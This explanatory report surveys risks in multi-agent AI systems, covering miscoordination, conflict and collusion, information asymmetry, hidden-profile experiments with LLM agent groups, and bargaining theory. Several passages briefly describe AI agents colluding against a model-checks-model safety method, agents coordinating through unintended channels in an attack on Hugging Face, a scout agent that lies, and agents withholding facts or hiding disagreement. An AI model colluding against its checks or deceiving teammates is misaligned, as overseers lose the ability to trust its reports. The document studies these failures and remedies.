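# Risk factors in multi-agent systems: information asymmetry, network effects, selection pressures and destabilising dynamics

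## The four risk factors and the failures they lead to

An AI agent is a system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal over several steps. Most current agents consist of a large language model and software that lets it use tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes such an agent as working in a loop. The agent plans how to make progress, acts, observes the outcome and starts again.

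A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another. They may interact through messages, a file they both edit, or a market in which they both set prices. The agents can have the same design. For example, a company can start a hundred copies of one agent, each working from its own record of the task. When Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, they found that few were deliberately connecting agents across departments. The main exception was coding tools, in which a lead agent often hands parts of a job to worker agents that run in parallel. But agents that serve different employees can also interact without anyone planning it, through a shared calendar or codebase.

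A multi-agent system can fail even when every agent in it works as intended. This became a practical concern in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts that the agents coordinated through unintended channels. The foundation had published a taxonomy of such failures in February 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025). It distinguishes failure modes, the kinds of bad outcome, from risk factors, the mechanisms that cause them.

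### Three failure modes

The failure mode depends on whether the agents have the same goal and on whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Drivers on a road, for example, all want to avoid a crash and don't mind whether everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right. Each convention is an equilibrium, a state in which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone, because a driver who switches sides while the others don't will cause an accident. Individual skill does not help drivers choose between the two equilibria. In a two-player game of pure opposition, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least a certain result whatever the opponent does. Partners with a common goal have no such guarantee, because the right move for each depends on what the other does.

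Hammond and colleagues showed this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They trained one copy on American driving rules, under which cars move right to let an ambulance pass, and the other on Indian rules, under which they assumed cars move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated encounters, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without this training. It is a toy experiment on an obsolete model, but the failures did not come from a lack of ability, since the model rarely failed without the extra training.

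Better models may not fix miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect improvement as models became better at communicating and at reasoning about others. But Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) found that capability did not predict cooperation even under about the easiest conditions possible, where agents were explicitly told to help one another and lost nothing by doing so.

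In a conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate and end up off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Conflict in this sense doesn't require hostility. Hammond and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This serves the user well if only one assistant does it, but if all of them do, the restaurants fill up with bookings that nobody will use. This can be an equilibrium too, because an assistant that holds back alone only leaves its own user without a table.

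In collusion, by contrast, agents cooperate where their cooperation is unwanted and harms others. Drivers benefit most when two petrol stations on the same road undercut each other. But if each station's pricing program learns that the other will match any cut, both may settle on a high price, even though neither owner planned it. Agents with identical goals can also collude. Several AI safety methods use one model to check another's work, and these methods fail if the two models cooperate against the people who rely on the check.

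More capable models may make conflict and collusion worse, because in both cases the agents' goals differ from the outcome people want. All three failure modes have already appeared in experiments with recent models. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules in a simulated society of agents, cites examples of each from an Anthropic study of its Claude models.

### Four risk factors

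A risk factor makes a failure mode more likely or more severe, largely regardless of the agents' goals. For example, when one agent knows something another doesn't, teammates may fail at a joint task, and rivals may fail to reach a deal that would suit both.

The first risk factor is information asymmetry, in which agents hold different information relevant to a joint action. In the standard example, the seller of a used car knows its condition and the buyer does not. Even an honest seller with a good car may find no buyer, because a dishonest seller would make the same assurances. Hammond and colleagues trace such gaps to two sources. Sometimes agents have too little time or bandwidth to share everything, which better technology can ease. An agent may also gain by withholding what it knows, and more capable agents will not necessarily solve this problem, since it comes from their incentives.

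In the study of multi-agent risk, network effects are the effects on the whole group of who is connected to whom and how alike the agents are. Economists use the term differently, for products that gain value with each new user. Connections allow a cascade, in which an error or a behaviour spreads from agent to agent. To test how far facts decay along a chain, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite asked it ten factual questions about each article. It answered about 96% correctly at the start and under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Similarity between agents can lead to correlated failures. Agents built on the same model may share a blind spot and so fail in the same way at the same time, even if they never communicate. Cutting the links between them would not prevent this.

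Selection pressure is any process that keeps some behaviours and discards others. The most obvious example for current models is training, which adjusts a model step by step towards whatever scores well. Customers also exert selection pressure when they switch products, as do developers when they choose which version to build on. Selection is distinct from competition. Two pricing programs with fixed rules can compete for the same drivers for years without any selection if nobody adjusts or replaces them. Selection can also occur without a rival agent, as when a developer trains a single assistant on its users' approval, which may teach it to flatter them. Hammond and colleagues worry most about selection combined with competition. When developers keep the agents that beat other agents, they may unintentionally keep deception or aggression along with skill.

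The last of the four, destabilising dynamics, is runaway, cyclic, chaotic or abruptly changing behaviour that agents produce by reacting to one another. Even if a system has an equilibrium, where it could come to rest, its agents may never reach it. They may circle around it, or a slight change in how they learn may make it vanish. The cause is often a feedback loop, in which an output returns as an input and is amplified or damped. GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues, had language models manage shared resources such as a lake of fish. Even the best models sustained the resource in only 54% of runs. Hammond and colleagues connect this result to earlier research on shared-resource dilemmas, in which, when one agent took too much, the others often took more too, which depleted the stock faster.

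The taxonomy has three further factors. The first is commitment and trust. Agents miss good deals when they cannot make believable promises, but being able to make them also lets agents make believable threats. The second is emergent agency, where a group shows goals or abilities that no member has. The third is multi-agent security, which covers the new ways to attack and new targets that groups of agents create.

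### When two factors compound

Real failures often involve more than one factor. Hammond and colleagues sketch a conflict that starts from an information asymmetry, escalates through destabilising dynamics and then continues because the parties cannot trust each other. This sequence doesn't show whether the factors made one another worse. In the strict sense, two factors compound when they do more harm together than the total each would do alone.

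Suppose a team of agents handles customer complaints. The company has kept the agents that close cases fastest, which is selection pressure (factor A). Each agent sees only part of the customer's file, which is information asymmetry (factor B). The following failure rates are invented.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 5% | 10% |
| With A | 10% | 40% |

To test for compounding, one compares what B adds when A is present with what B adds when A is absent:

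(both − A alone) − (B alone − neither) = (40 − 10) − (10 − 5) = 25 percentage points

Each factor alone adds 5 points, so the team would fail in 15% of cases if the effects simply added up. It fails in 40%, and the extra 25 points come from the combination. A difference of zero would mean that the effects simply add up, and a negative one that they partly cancel out or overlap. The extra failures could arise because agents with partial files can usually manage by asking one another questions, but agents selected for speed have stopped asking.

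The test requires all four rates. A real incident provides only one case, from the bottom right cell of the table, where both factors are present. An investigator may therefore be able to establish that both factors were at work, but not that they compounded. The result also depends on the choice of scale. If the rate with both factors were 20%, the formula would still give 5 points of compounding, but a comparison of ratios would show none, because each factor would double the rate whether or not the other was present.

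### Limits of the taxonomy, and two alternatives

Hammond and colleagues stress that their risk factors are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. They classify their own driving experiment under both information asymmetry and selection pressure. Both labels fit, because neither model had information about the other's convention, and training had fixed a different one in each. Since the factors overlap, nobody can divide a set of failures neatly among them to determine which matters most.

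The taxonomy also names mechanisms without measuring them, which later experiments have begun to do. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers varied how much a supplier agent knew about the position of the purchaser agent it was bargaining with. In the weak condition, the supplier received a vague hint of urgency. In the moderate condition, it had confirmation that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no alternative supplier. Moderate asymmetry could make the market fail, while high asymmetry led the supplier to exploit its advantage. The strength of a factor may therefore change the kind of harm as well as the amount, which a list of mechanisms doesn't show.

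One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, considered multi-agent risks more a catalyst for other risks than a class of their own. This view fits fairly well with the idea of a risk factor, which can be a mechanism rather than a separate harm.

Other researchers classify the same failures differently. An example from Reid and colleagues helps to compare the schemes. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot forwards the request to a booking agent in plain text, without a departure airport or fare class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Under Hammond and colleagues' scheme, this is miscoordination caused by information asymmetry.

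Reid and colleagues first ask who governs the agents. One organisation may control all of them, several may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. The flight example belongs to the first tier, so the company can solve the problem by itself by making the chatbot fill in a form with required fields. If the booking agent had belonged to an airline, the two firms would have had to agree on the form. This classification is more useful than a list of mechanisms for deciding who should act, but less useful for explaining why the error arose. Reid and colleagues count "adaptation pressures" and "information and capability asymmetries" as risk factors, much as Hammond and colleagues do, but they use "destabilising dynamics" for a narrow failure mode in which many agents respond to one signal at once and overwhelm the system they all use.

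A third approach starts from records of what went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents more than 1,600 annotated traces, or logs of runs, from seven popular software frameworks. Its failure categories, known as MAST, come from a close reading of 150 traces. Agreement between annotators was 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the finished task. The wrong flight would fall into the second group, as a failure to ask for clarification. Reid and colleagues cite a finding from this work that roughly one failure in three arose between the agents. That share comes from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 and may well have changed since.

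MAST has stronger empirical support than the other two schemes but a narrower scope. As *Guardrails Between Agents* points out, it covers designed systems with a single owner, so conflict or collusion between different companies' agents is mostly outside its scope. A newer taxonomy of the same type, in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), is based on 3,211 failed runs and has 26 specific labels under 17 broader categories. A sample of 50 runs was enough to recover all the broader categories, but some labels were so rare that they seldom appeared even in large samples. Poor information sharing was among the rarest. This is weak evidence that information asymmetry does little harm, because annotators can label only what a log contains and can easily miss a fact that an agent never mentioned.

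## Groups that miss an answer their members hold between them

Researchers can detect a fact that nobody mentions if they decide in advance who knows what. Psychologists have done this since the 1980s with the hidden-profile task, in which the facts that every member knows favour a wrong option. Each member also knows something that the others don't, and together these unshared facts reveal the right option. All the members want the right answer and gain nothing by withholding facts, so a failure is miscoordination caused by information asymmetry.

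Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. When every student read all three full profiles, 83% of the groups chose A. In the remaining groups, each student learned all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Between them the four students still had A's full profile, yet only 18% of these groups chose A.

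Discussion did little to correct the students' first impressions. In one version of the experiment, 61% of the students preferred B before they talked and 75% did afterwards. The instructions had warned them that they might not all have read the same information. Seven groups with split information did choose A, but each included at least two students who had preferred A from the start.

### How a group agrees on the wrong option

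Suppose four agents have to choose a supplier for their company, and every fact carries the same weight.

| | Facts for supplier A | Facts for supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | low price, fast delivery, long warranty | few defects |
| Agent 2 | the same three | sound finances |
| Agent 3 | the same three | spare capacity |
| Agent 4 | the same three | free returns |
| All four together | 3 facts | 4 facts |

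Each of the four agents sees the same three reasons for A and a different one for B, so all four begin by favouring A. Together they have four reasons for B and only three for A. None of them has false information or makes a reasoning error.

Stasser and Titus explain the outcome by biased sampling. People mention only some of what they know, and a shared fact has more chances to come up because anyone can mention it. If each agent mentions each fact it knows with a probability of one half, then:

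chance that a given shared fact comes up = 1 − (1/2)⁴ ≈ 94%

chance that all four unshared facts come up = (1/2)⁴ ≈ 6%

If one of the four stays unmentioned, the discussion can end in a tie at best. The real odds are probably worse than 6%, because people also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. Agent 1 prefers A, so it is more likely to mention the price than the defects. It then hears three colleagues agree and becomes more confident, although all four opinions rest on the same three facts.

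Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found the same preference for shared facts in groups of three who had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information came up.

Hidden profiles are designed to be a worst case. If all the agents had known the reasons for B, and the reasons for A had been scattered among them, each would have started with the right answer, and its colleagues' silence would have done no harm. None of the experiments below measures how often real teams of agents face a hidden profile.

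### Language models on the same task

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents must decide where to evacuate people. They all know that West City lies across a bridge, that East Town lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river has almost reached the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. The right choice is North Hill, which also has a driveway. This task is harder than choosing the supplier, because the truck's route seems unimportant until someone connects it with the fire.

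Most of the tasks came from GPT-4.1, which generated 200 candidates. Li and colleagues kept the 57 on which GPT-4.1 agents, before any discussion, were right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own share. They ran every task ten times on each of 15 models. Single agents with all the facts had an average accuracy of 80.7%, compared with 30.1% for groups with split facts after discussion. Groups of Gemini-2.5-Pro agents did best, at 67%, while groups of GPT-5-Nano agents were no more accurate after discussion than before.

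People did somewhat better than GPT-4.1 on three of these tasks, but they failed in much the same way. Discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from under 1% to 23%, compared with 73% when the model had all the facts.

Discussion helped less in larger groups. It added 35 percentage points in GPT-4.1 groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven, though Li and colleagues had only five tasks for the largest groups. The sampling argument predicts such a decline, because if each unshared fact has a one-half chance of coming up, seven such facts would all come up in fewer than 1% of discussions.

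These models are now old, but most of the newer ones that Anthropic tested in August 2026 did no better. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four Claude agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. Each model played 400 episodes, and a group succeeded if most of its members voted for the better option. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models succeeded in 17% to 36% of episodes, which is worse than the 50% expected from a single coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

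Anthropic concludes that performance rises with a model's intelligence, but Li and colleagues found that neither size nor individual accuracy reliably predicted performance. Much of the rise in Anthropic's results comes from one model, and even that model failed about one time in seven on problems that a single agent could solve.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark, because they evidently depend a great deal on how researchers run the discussion. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, report 15% on HiddenBench for groups of the small model Qwen3-8B that spoke in a fixed order. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, measured 64% for the same model before they trained it.

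### When a correct minority can win

Sometimes one agent does work out the right answer, and the group still has to come round to it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, modelled this step with three rates:

- *c* is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- *a* is how often an agent that does so also adopts that answer privately.
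- *γ* measures how much more often visible disagreement moves agents towards the right answer than away from it.

In each round, a small correct minority changes in size by a factor of

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*

The minority grows if this factor exceeds 1, which happens when *c* is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). With *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.6, the threshold is 0.6/1.1, or about 55%. If agents hide their disagreement more often than that, the correct minority dies out. The model doesn't let new facts enter the discussion, so it can't explain how a group recovers when nobody starts with the right answer.

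Mansuri and colleagues estimated the rates for nine language models by comparing what each agent told its team with what it answered in a separate query that it believed nobody would see. Agents hid disagreement less often when instructed to answer honestly, and more often when instructed to value cohesion. Teams further above their threshold gained less from discussion, as the model predicts, although this pattern was unclear on one of the four benchmarks.

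Models that reasoned at length before answering hid their disagreement less often, but they adopted the majority's view more readily and shared mainly the evidence that supported their own answer. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion. The stronger models also gained more when their reasoning was switched off. These results suggest that more intelligence may not solve the problem, though Mansuri and colleagues restricted their agents to a rigid message format with at most one private clue per turn.

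### What a message has to contain

Agents that share freely can still miss an answer if they share their estimates without the facts behind them. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of an order for one of two equally common connectors. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If they exchange the types, they can tell whether the order is right. If they exchange only their estimates of the probability of a match, each accurately reports 50% whichever type it has seen, and neither learns anything. In 60 test cases of this kind, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer 44 times, while passing on the facts gave it every time.

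Exchanging probabilities is enough when each agent has independent evidence about the same thing, such as separate sensor readings from one machine. A formula can then combine the estimates exactly, as long as it corrects for evidence common to all the agents, which a simple sum would count several times. In a hidden profile, however, agents that exchange only votes or confidence scores don't receive the facts that would change their answers.

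Who speaks first also matters when messages must be short. Suppose one agent holds a manual with 64 yes-or-no entries, and another knows which entry the team needs. If the first agent has to speak without knowing the question, it must send all 64 bits to be sure of including the answer. If the second agent asks first, the question takes 6 bits, since 2⁶ = 64, and the reply takes one. Chu and Shen tested this with a limit of 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Teams that asked first answered all 100 cases correctly, while teams that sent whatever entries they could answered 74.

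A compact code removed this advantage for small manuals, because the whole manual then fitted into the message. With 1,024 entries and a larger message limit, the manual still fitted, but the receiving model found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. It found all 25 when Chu and Shen gave it more room to reason. *Silo-Bench* (2026) similarly reports that agents with split data found sensible ways to exchange it but failed to compute the correct result from what they shared.

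### One liar or one dissenter

A group that ignores a lone dissenter is too sceptical of that agent. Anthropic's companion experiment tested for the opposite error, trusting an agent too much. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on four scripted scouts, whose reports covered overlapping parts of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

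Anthropic compared the listener with two simple policies. One averages all the reports regardless of contradictions, and the other discards the liar's reports once two other scouts have contradicted them. As the dishonest scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models fell to 62%.

In both experiments, one source disagrees with the rest. The listener should ignore the lying scout, but the group should believe the teammate with the decisive fact. An instruction to be more suspicious would help with the scout and hurt with the teammate. To see why no single level of trust works, suppose that an agent meets two situations equally often. In one, 90% of lone reports are false, and in the other only 10% are. The agent accepts a lone report with probability *q* in both. Its error rates are:

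where most lone reports are false: 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.8*q*

where most lone reports are true: 0.1*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*) = 0.9 − 0.8*q*

The average is 50% for any *q*, so changing the level of trust only moves errors from one situation to the other. An agent that can tell the situations apart can reject every lone report in one and accept them all in the other, which cuts its error rate to 10% in both. This may be why Mythos 5 did best on hidden profiles and also resisted the lying scout.

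Anthropic argues that human trust is conditional in this way, and that institutions support it. Courts discount testimony from people with a stake in the case but protect a lone witness, and people who lie risk their reputations. Agents mostly lack such institutions.

When judging a report, an agent could check without outside help whether anyone else was in a position to know. The lying scout contradicts others about something they also observed, while the teammate reports something nobody else has seen. A listener can trust a source less for contradicting other observers without trusting it less for reporting something new. This fails if the liar invents facts that nobody can check, and those inventions can then spread through a team.

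A source's track record also matters. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), agents judge their peers by past interactions before deciding whom to believe. Their accuracy dropped sharply when they trusted the wrong peer, so a good record can also lead agents to accept a wrong answer.

### Remedies

Asking each agent for a separate first answer protects it from pressure to conform, but this helps little in a hidden profile because few agents disagree at the start. On HiddenBench, only 8% to 22% of answers were right before discussion, depending on the model. Stasser and Titus also had their students record a private preference before the discussion, and most groups still failed.

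Getting the unshared facts into the open works much better. Li and colleagues compared several procedures on 18 of their tasks:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises the disclosed facts each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and objections, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's first message contains all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

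The last row suggests that these agents had little trouble believing or using a fact once they heard it. Distrust may therefore explain less of the failure than Anthropic's comparison with the lying scout implies. Gemini-2.5-Flash would probably gain less on the whole benchmark, where it averaged 55% with ordinary discussion.

An agent can easily share everything it knows when that is a dozen short facts, but this is much harder when it has read thousands of pages. It also can't share just the facts that only it knows, because it doesn't know what the others have read. The procedure in the third row avoids both problems. For two rounds, each agent gives one or two facts relevant to the decision and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then sums up the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. Plain instructions were less effective. On three tasks, telling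 GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised their accuracy from 23% to only 47%.

Assigning an agent to argue against the others can raise or lower a group's accuracy. On the same three tasks, one such agent raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 23% to 49%, but lowered that of Gemini-2.5-Flash groups from 89% to 31%.

Babu and colleagues instead used a controller that decides after each message what the discussion needs. It may prompt the agent that has spoken least to share a new fact, or the agent that disagrees most to explain its position. Across 12 models, the best version of the controller averaged 83% on HiddenBench, compared with 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order. DeepSeek-v4-Pro's score rose from 43% to 100%. The controller also beat agents that had all the facts but could not discuss them, by 13 points on average. This takes extra computation because the system tries out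 several possible next messages before choosing one. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a related benefit for people, who revealed more of their private facts when a language model moderated the group.

Training can also change how agents share information. Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for each fact it shared that made the right option look more probable to its teammates. If a fact raises that probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates, the agent receives two bits of reward, one for each teammate. They also rewarded useful questions and penalised invented facts. After training, Qwen3-8B's score on HiddenBench rose from 64% to 75%, and the share of private facts that its agents disclosed rose from 69% to 74%. But across the three models they trained, the share of conversations in which an agent withheld useful information stayed at about 19%.

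All of these remedies depend on the agents sharing a goal. An agent that benefits from being the only one to know a fact could leave it out of its first message, and its teammates would have no way to tell.

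## Bargaining when each side has private information

Information asymmetry can also prevent deals between agents with different goals, as when an honest used-car seller finds no buyer. Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that a whole market can fail this way.

Suppose the used cars in a town are worth between $0 and $10,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. If buyers could see the quality, every owner would sell. But only the owners know it, so all the cars have to sell for the same price. At $6,000, owners of cars worth more than that keep them. The remaining cars are worth an average of $3,000 to their owners and $4,500 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay $6,000. If the price drops to $4,000, more owners withdraw, and the average car on offer is worth only $3,000 to a buyer. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average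 at most three quarters of that price to buyers, so nobody trades. The market would survive if each car were worth more than twice as much to buyers as to its owner.

In this market only the sellers have private information, but when two agents bargain, both usually do. The buyer doesn't know the lowest price the seller would accept, and the seller doesn't know the highest price the buyer would pay.

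### Two sealed offers

Suppose an item is worth *s* to the seller who owns it and *b* to a buyer. Each knows only its own value, and both know that the other's is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In the bargaining game from *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983), each side submits a sealed offer. If the buyer's offer is higher than the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise the seller keeps the item.

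If the buyer and seller both named their true values, they would trade whenever *b* exceeds *s*, which is half the time. But a buyer who offers slightly less than its true value pays less whenever a trade still happens, and the seller has the same reason to ask for more. Each must decide how far to move its price from its true value.

Suppose the seller's offers are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12, as they turn out to be in equilibrium. The buyer considers raising its offer *p* by a tiny amount *d*. This adds a chance of 3/2 × *d* of making a trade worth *b* − *p*. It also costs the buyer *d*/2 in every trade it would have made anyway, and the chance of such a trade is 3/2 × (*p* − 1/4). The best offer is the one at which the gain equals the cost:

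*b* − *p* = 1/2 × (*p* − 1/4), so *p* = 2/3 × *b* + 1/12

The same reasoning for the seller gives the other half of the equilibrium:

seller's offer = 2/3 × *s* + 1/4

A buyer with a value of 0.7 therefore offers 0.55. If the seller's value is 0.3, it asks for 0.45 and they trade at 0.50. If the seller's value is 0.6, it asks for 0.65 and they don't trade, although any price between 0.6 and 0.7 would have suited both.

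Setting the two offers against each other shows that trade happens only if *b* exceeds *s* by at least 1/4. The following figures compare this with a pair that makes every worthwhile trade:

| | Every worthwhile trade | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of trade | 1/2 | 9/32 (28%) |
| Average gain | 1/6 | 9/64 |
| Share of the possible gain | 100% | 27/32 (84%) |

The pair misses 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the gain, because the missed trades are the least valuable. Each side expects the other to shade its offer and knows roughly by how much, so neither is fooled.

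### Why better bargainers cannot remove the loss

Other rules, such as several rounds of offers or a neutral broker, might reduce the loss, but *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no rules can remove it entirely.

Their proof uses the revelation principle to cover every possible bargaining game at once. For any equilibrium of any game, suppose a broker privately asks both sides for their true values, works out what each would have done in the game, and carries out the result. Neither side can gain by lying, because the broker would then choose the move that suits the false value, which is no better for that side than its own equilibrium move. Bargainers can therefore achieve anything they could in the original game by reporting honestly to some broker, so the proof only needs to consider brokers.

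A broker has to give the buyer and seller a reason to report their values honestly. If the buyer's price rises with the value it reports, the buyer will understate that value. One solution is to charge the buyer the seller's value, *s*, and pay the seller the buyer's value, *b*. Neither side's report then affects its own price, so both can be honest, and every worthwhile trade takes place. But the buyer and seller each gain *b* − *s*, while the trade creates only *b* − *s* in total, so someone has to subsidise the difference. If the values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the subsidy averages 1/6, as much as the trades themselves are worth. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no broker can secure every worthwhile trade for a smaller subsidy if both sides are free to walk away.

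They also show that no game without a subsidy gives a higher average gain in this example than the equilibrium with two sealed offers. A fixed price of 1/2, for instance, leads to trade in a quarter of cases and captures 75% of the possible gain.

More intelligence therefore doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes that both sides bargain perfectly, and it may even hurt. Two naive agents that always named their true values would make every worthwhile trade, until one of them learned to misstate its value to get a better price. Lewis and colleagues similarly found in 2017 that an agent trained to negotiate by being rewarded for good results failed to reach agreement with humans more often than one trained to imitate people.

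Bargaining for longer doesn't avoid the problem either, because delay reduces the gain from a deal. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* models two sides that reveal their values gradually over a series of offers, and do so faster when delay reduces the gain more.

The theorem has exceptions. If both sides know that the buyer's value is higher, any fixed price between their two ranges of possible values works. A fixed price can also work when only a few values are possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose value is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3. A price of 2 then secures every worthwhile trade, but no longer does so if the values in between have even a small probability. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2015) drops the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader with or without the item. Without that assumption, efficient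 trade is often possible.

Whether traders can refuse to take part also matters. Economists had already designed arrangements that achieve efficient trade without a subsidy, but some traders who know their own value expect to lose under them. A company that owns both agents could impose such an arrangement, but two separate companies would have to agree to it, preferably before either knew what the item was worth to it.

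### The same problem in war

Both sides lose something in a war, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states sometimes fail to find one and identified two main reasons. They may be unable to commit to keeping the agreement, and each has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it.

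In a standard bargaining model, shown here with invented numbers, two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Country 2 has a 60% chance of winning if its army is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak, and only country 2 knows which it is. It therefore expects 50 from a war if strong and 20 if weak. Country 1 makes a single offer.

| Country 1 offers | If country 2 is weak | If country 2 is strong |
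|---|---|---|
| 50 | Peace; country 1 keeps 50 | Peace; country 1 keeps 50 |
| 20 | Peace; country 1 keeps 80 | War; country 1 expects 30 |

If country 1 believes there is a 20% chance that its opponent is strong, the low offer gives it 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70 on average, compared with 50 for the safe offer. The low offer has the better average as long as country 1 puts the chance of a strong opponent below 60%. Country 1 therefore makes the low offer, and war follows whenever country 2 is strong, even though both countries would have preferred a 60 to 40 split of the territory to war. A strong country 2 can't prevent the war by announcing its strength, because a weak one would make the same announcement.

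The buyer who offered 0.55 for an item worth 0.7 took the same kind of gamble, giving up some good deals to get better terms in the rest. In Fearon's account, war can start without either side making a mistake, though mistakes can also cause it, as when an agent takes a rival's ignorance for hostility.

### Replacing claims with proof

The discussion so far has assumed that agents can make any claim, true or not. If an agent can prove what it knows, private information may come out even when no one is required to disclose it. Grossman and Milgrom showed this in separate papers in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling.

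Suppose four cars are worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000 to buyers, and a mechanic will certify any car's value for free. Without certificates, buyers offer the average of $2,500. The owner of the best car gets a certificate and sells for $4,000. The other three cars are worth $2,000 on average, so the owner of the $3,000 car gets a certificate too. The last two average $1,500, so the owner of the $2,000 car does the same. Buyers then correctly assume that a car without a certificate is the worst one.

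The argument requires proof to be cheap and buyers to know that every owner could provide it. If some honest owners can't get a certificate, buyers can't treat silence as an admission that a car is bad, and owners of bad cars can hide among them. The argument also works best when the informed side wants others to think as highly of its goods as possible. A buyer who is bargaining has reason not to prove exactly how much it would pay, because the seller could then charge that amount. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses cases in which the informed side would rather not fully reveal its private information. These cases have more than one possible equilibrium outcome, and in some the informed side is worse off than if it had no proof to show.

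Proving strength may also reveal a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which country 2 has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who confirm that its army is strong will also learn where the weak point is. Country 1 would attack the weak point if it knew the location but would not risk a guess. A strong country 2 therefore refuses the inspection, and the war still happens.

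DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each side hands its decisions to a program that the other side's program can examine. The program discloses its owner's secret and keeps to the agreed settlement only if the other program would do likewise. Otherwise it keeps the secret and punishes the other side. Country 2 can then admit the inspectors, because country 1's program has ruled out the attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain every efficient outcome in which each player does at least as well as it would under punishment. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, whose theorem concerns agents that cannot verify each other's reports.

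Two programs that each simulate the other before acting could run forever. To avoid this, with a small probability *ε*, each program cooperates without simulating the other. A cheat can exploit this, but its average gain is at most (1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when *ε* = 1%.

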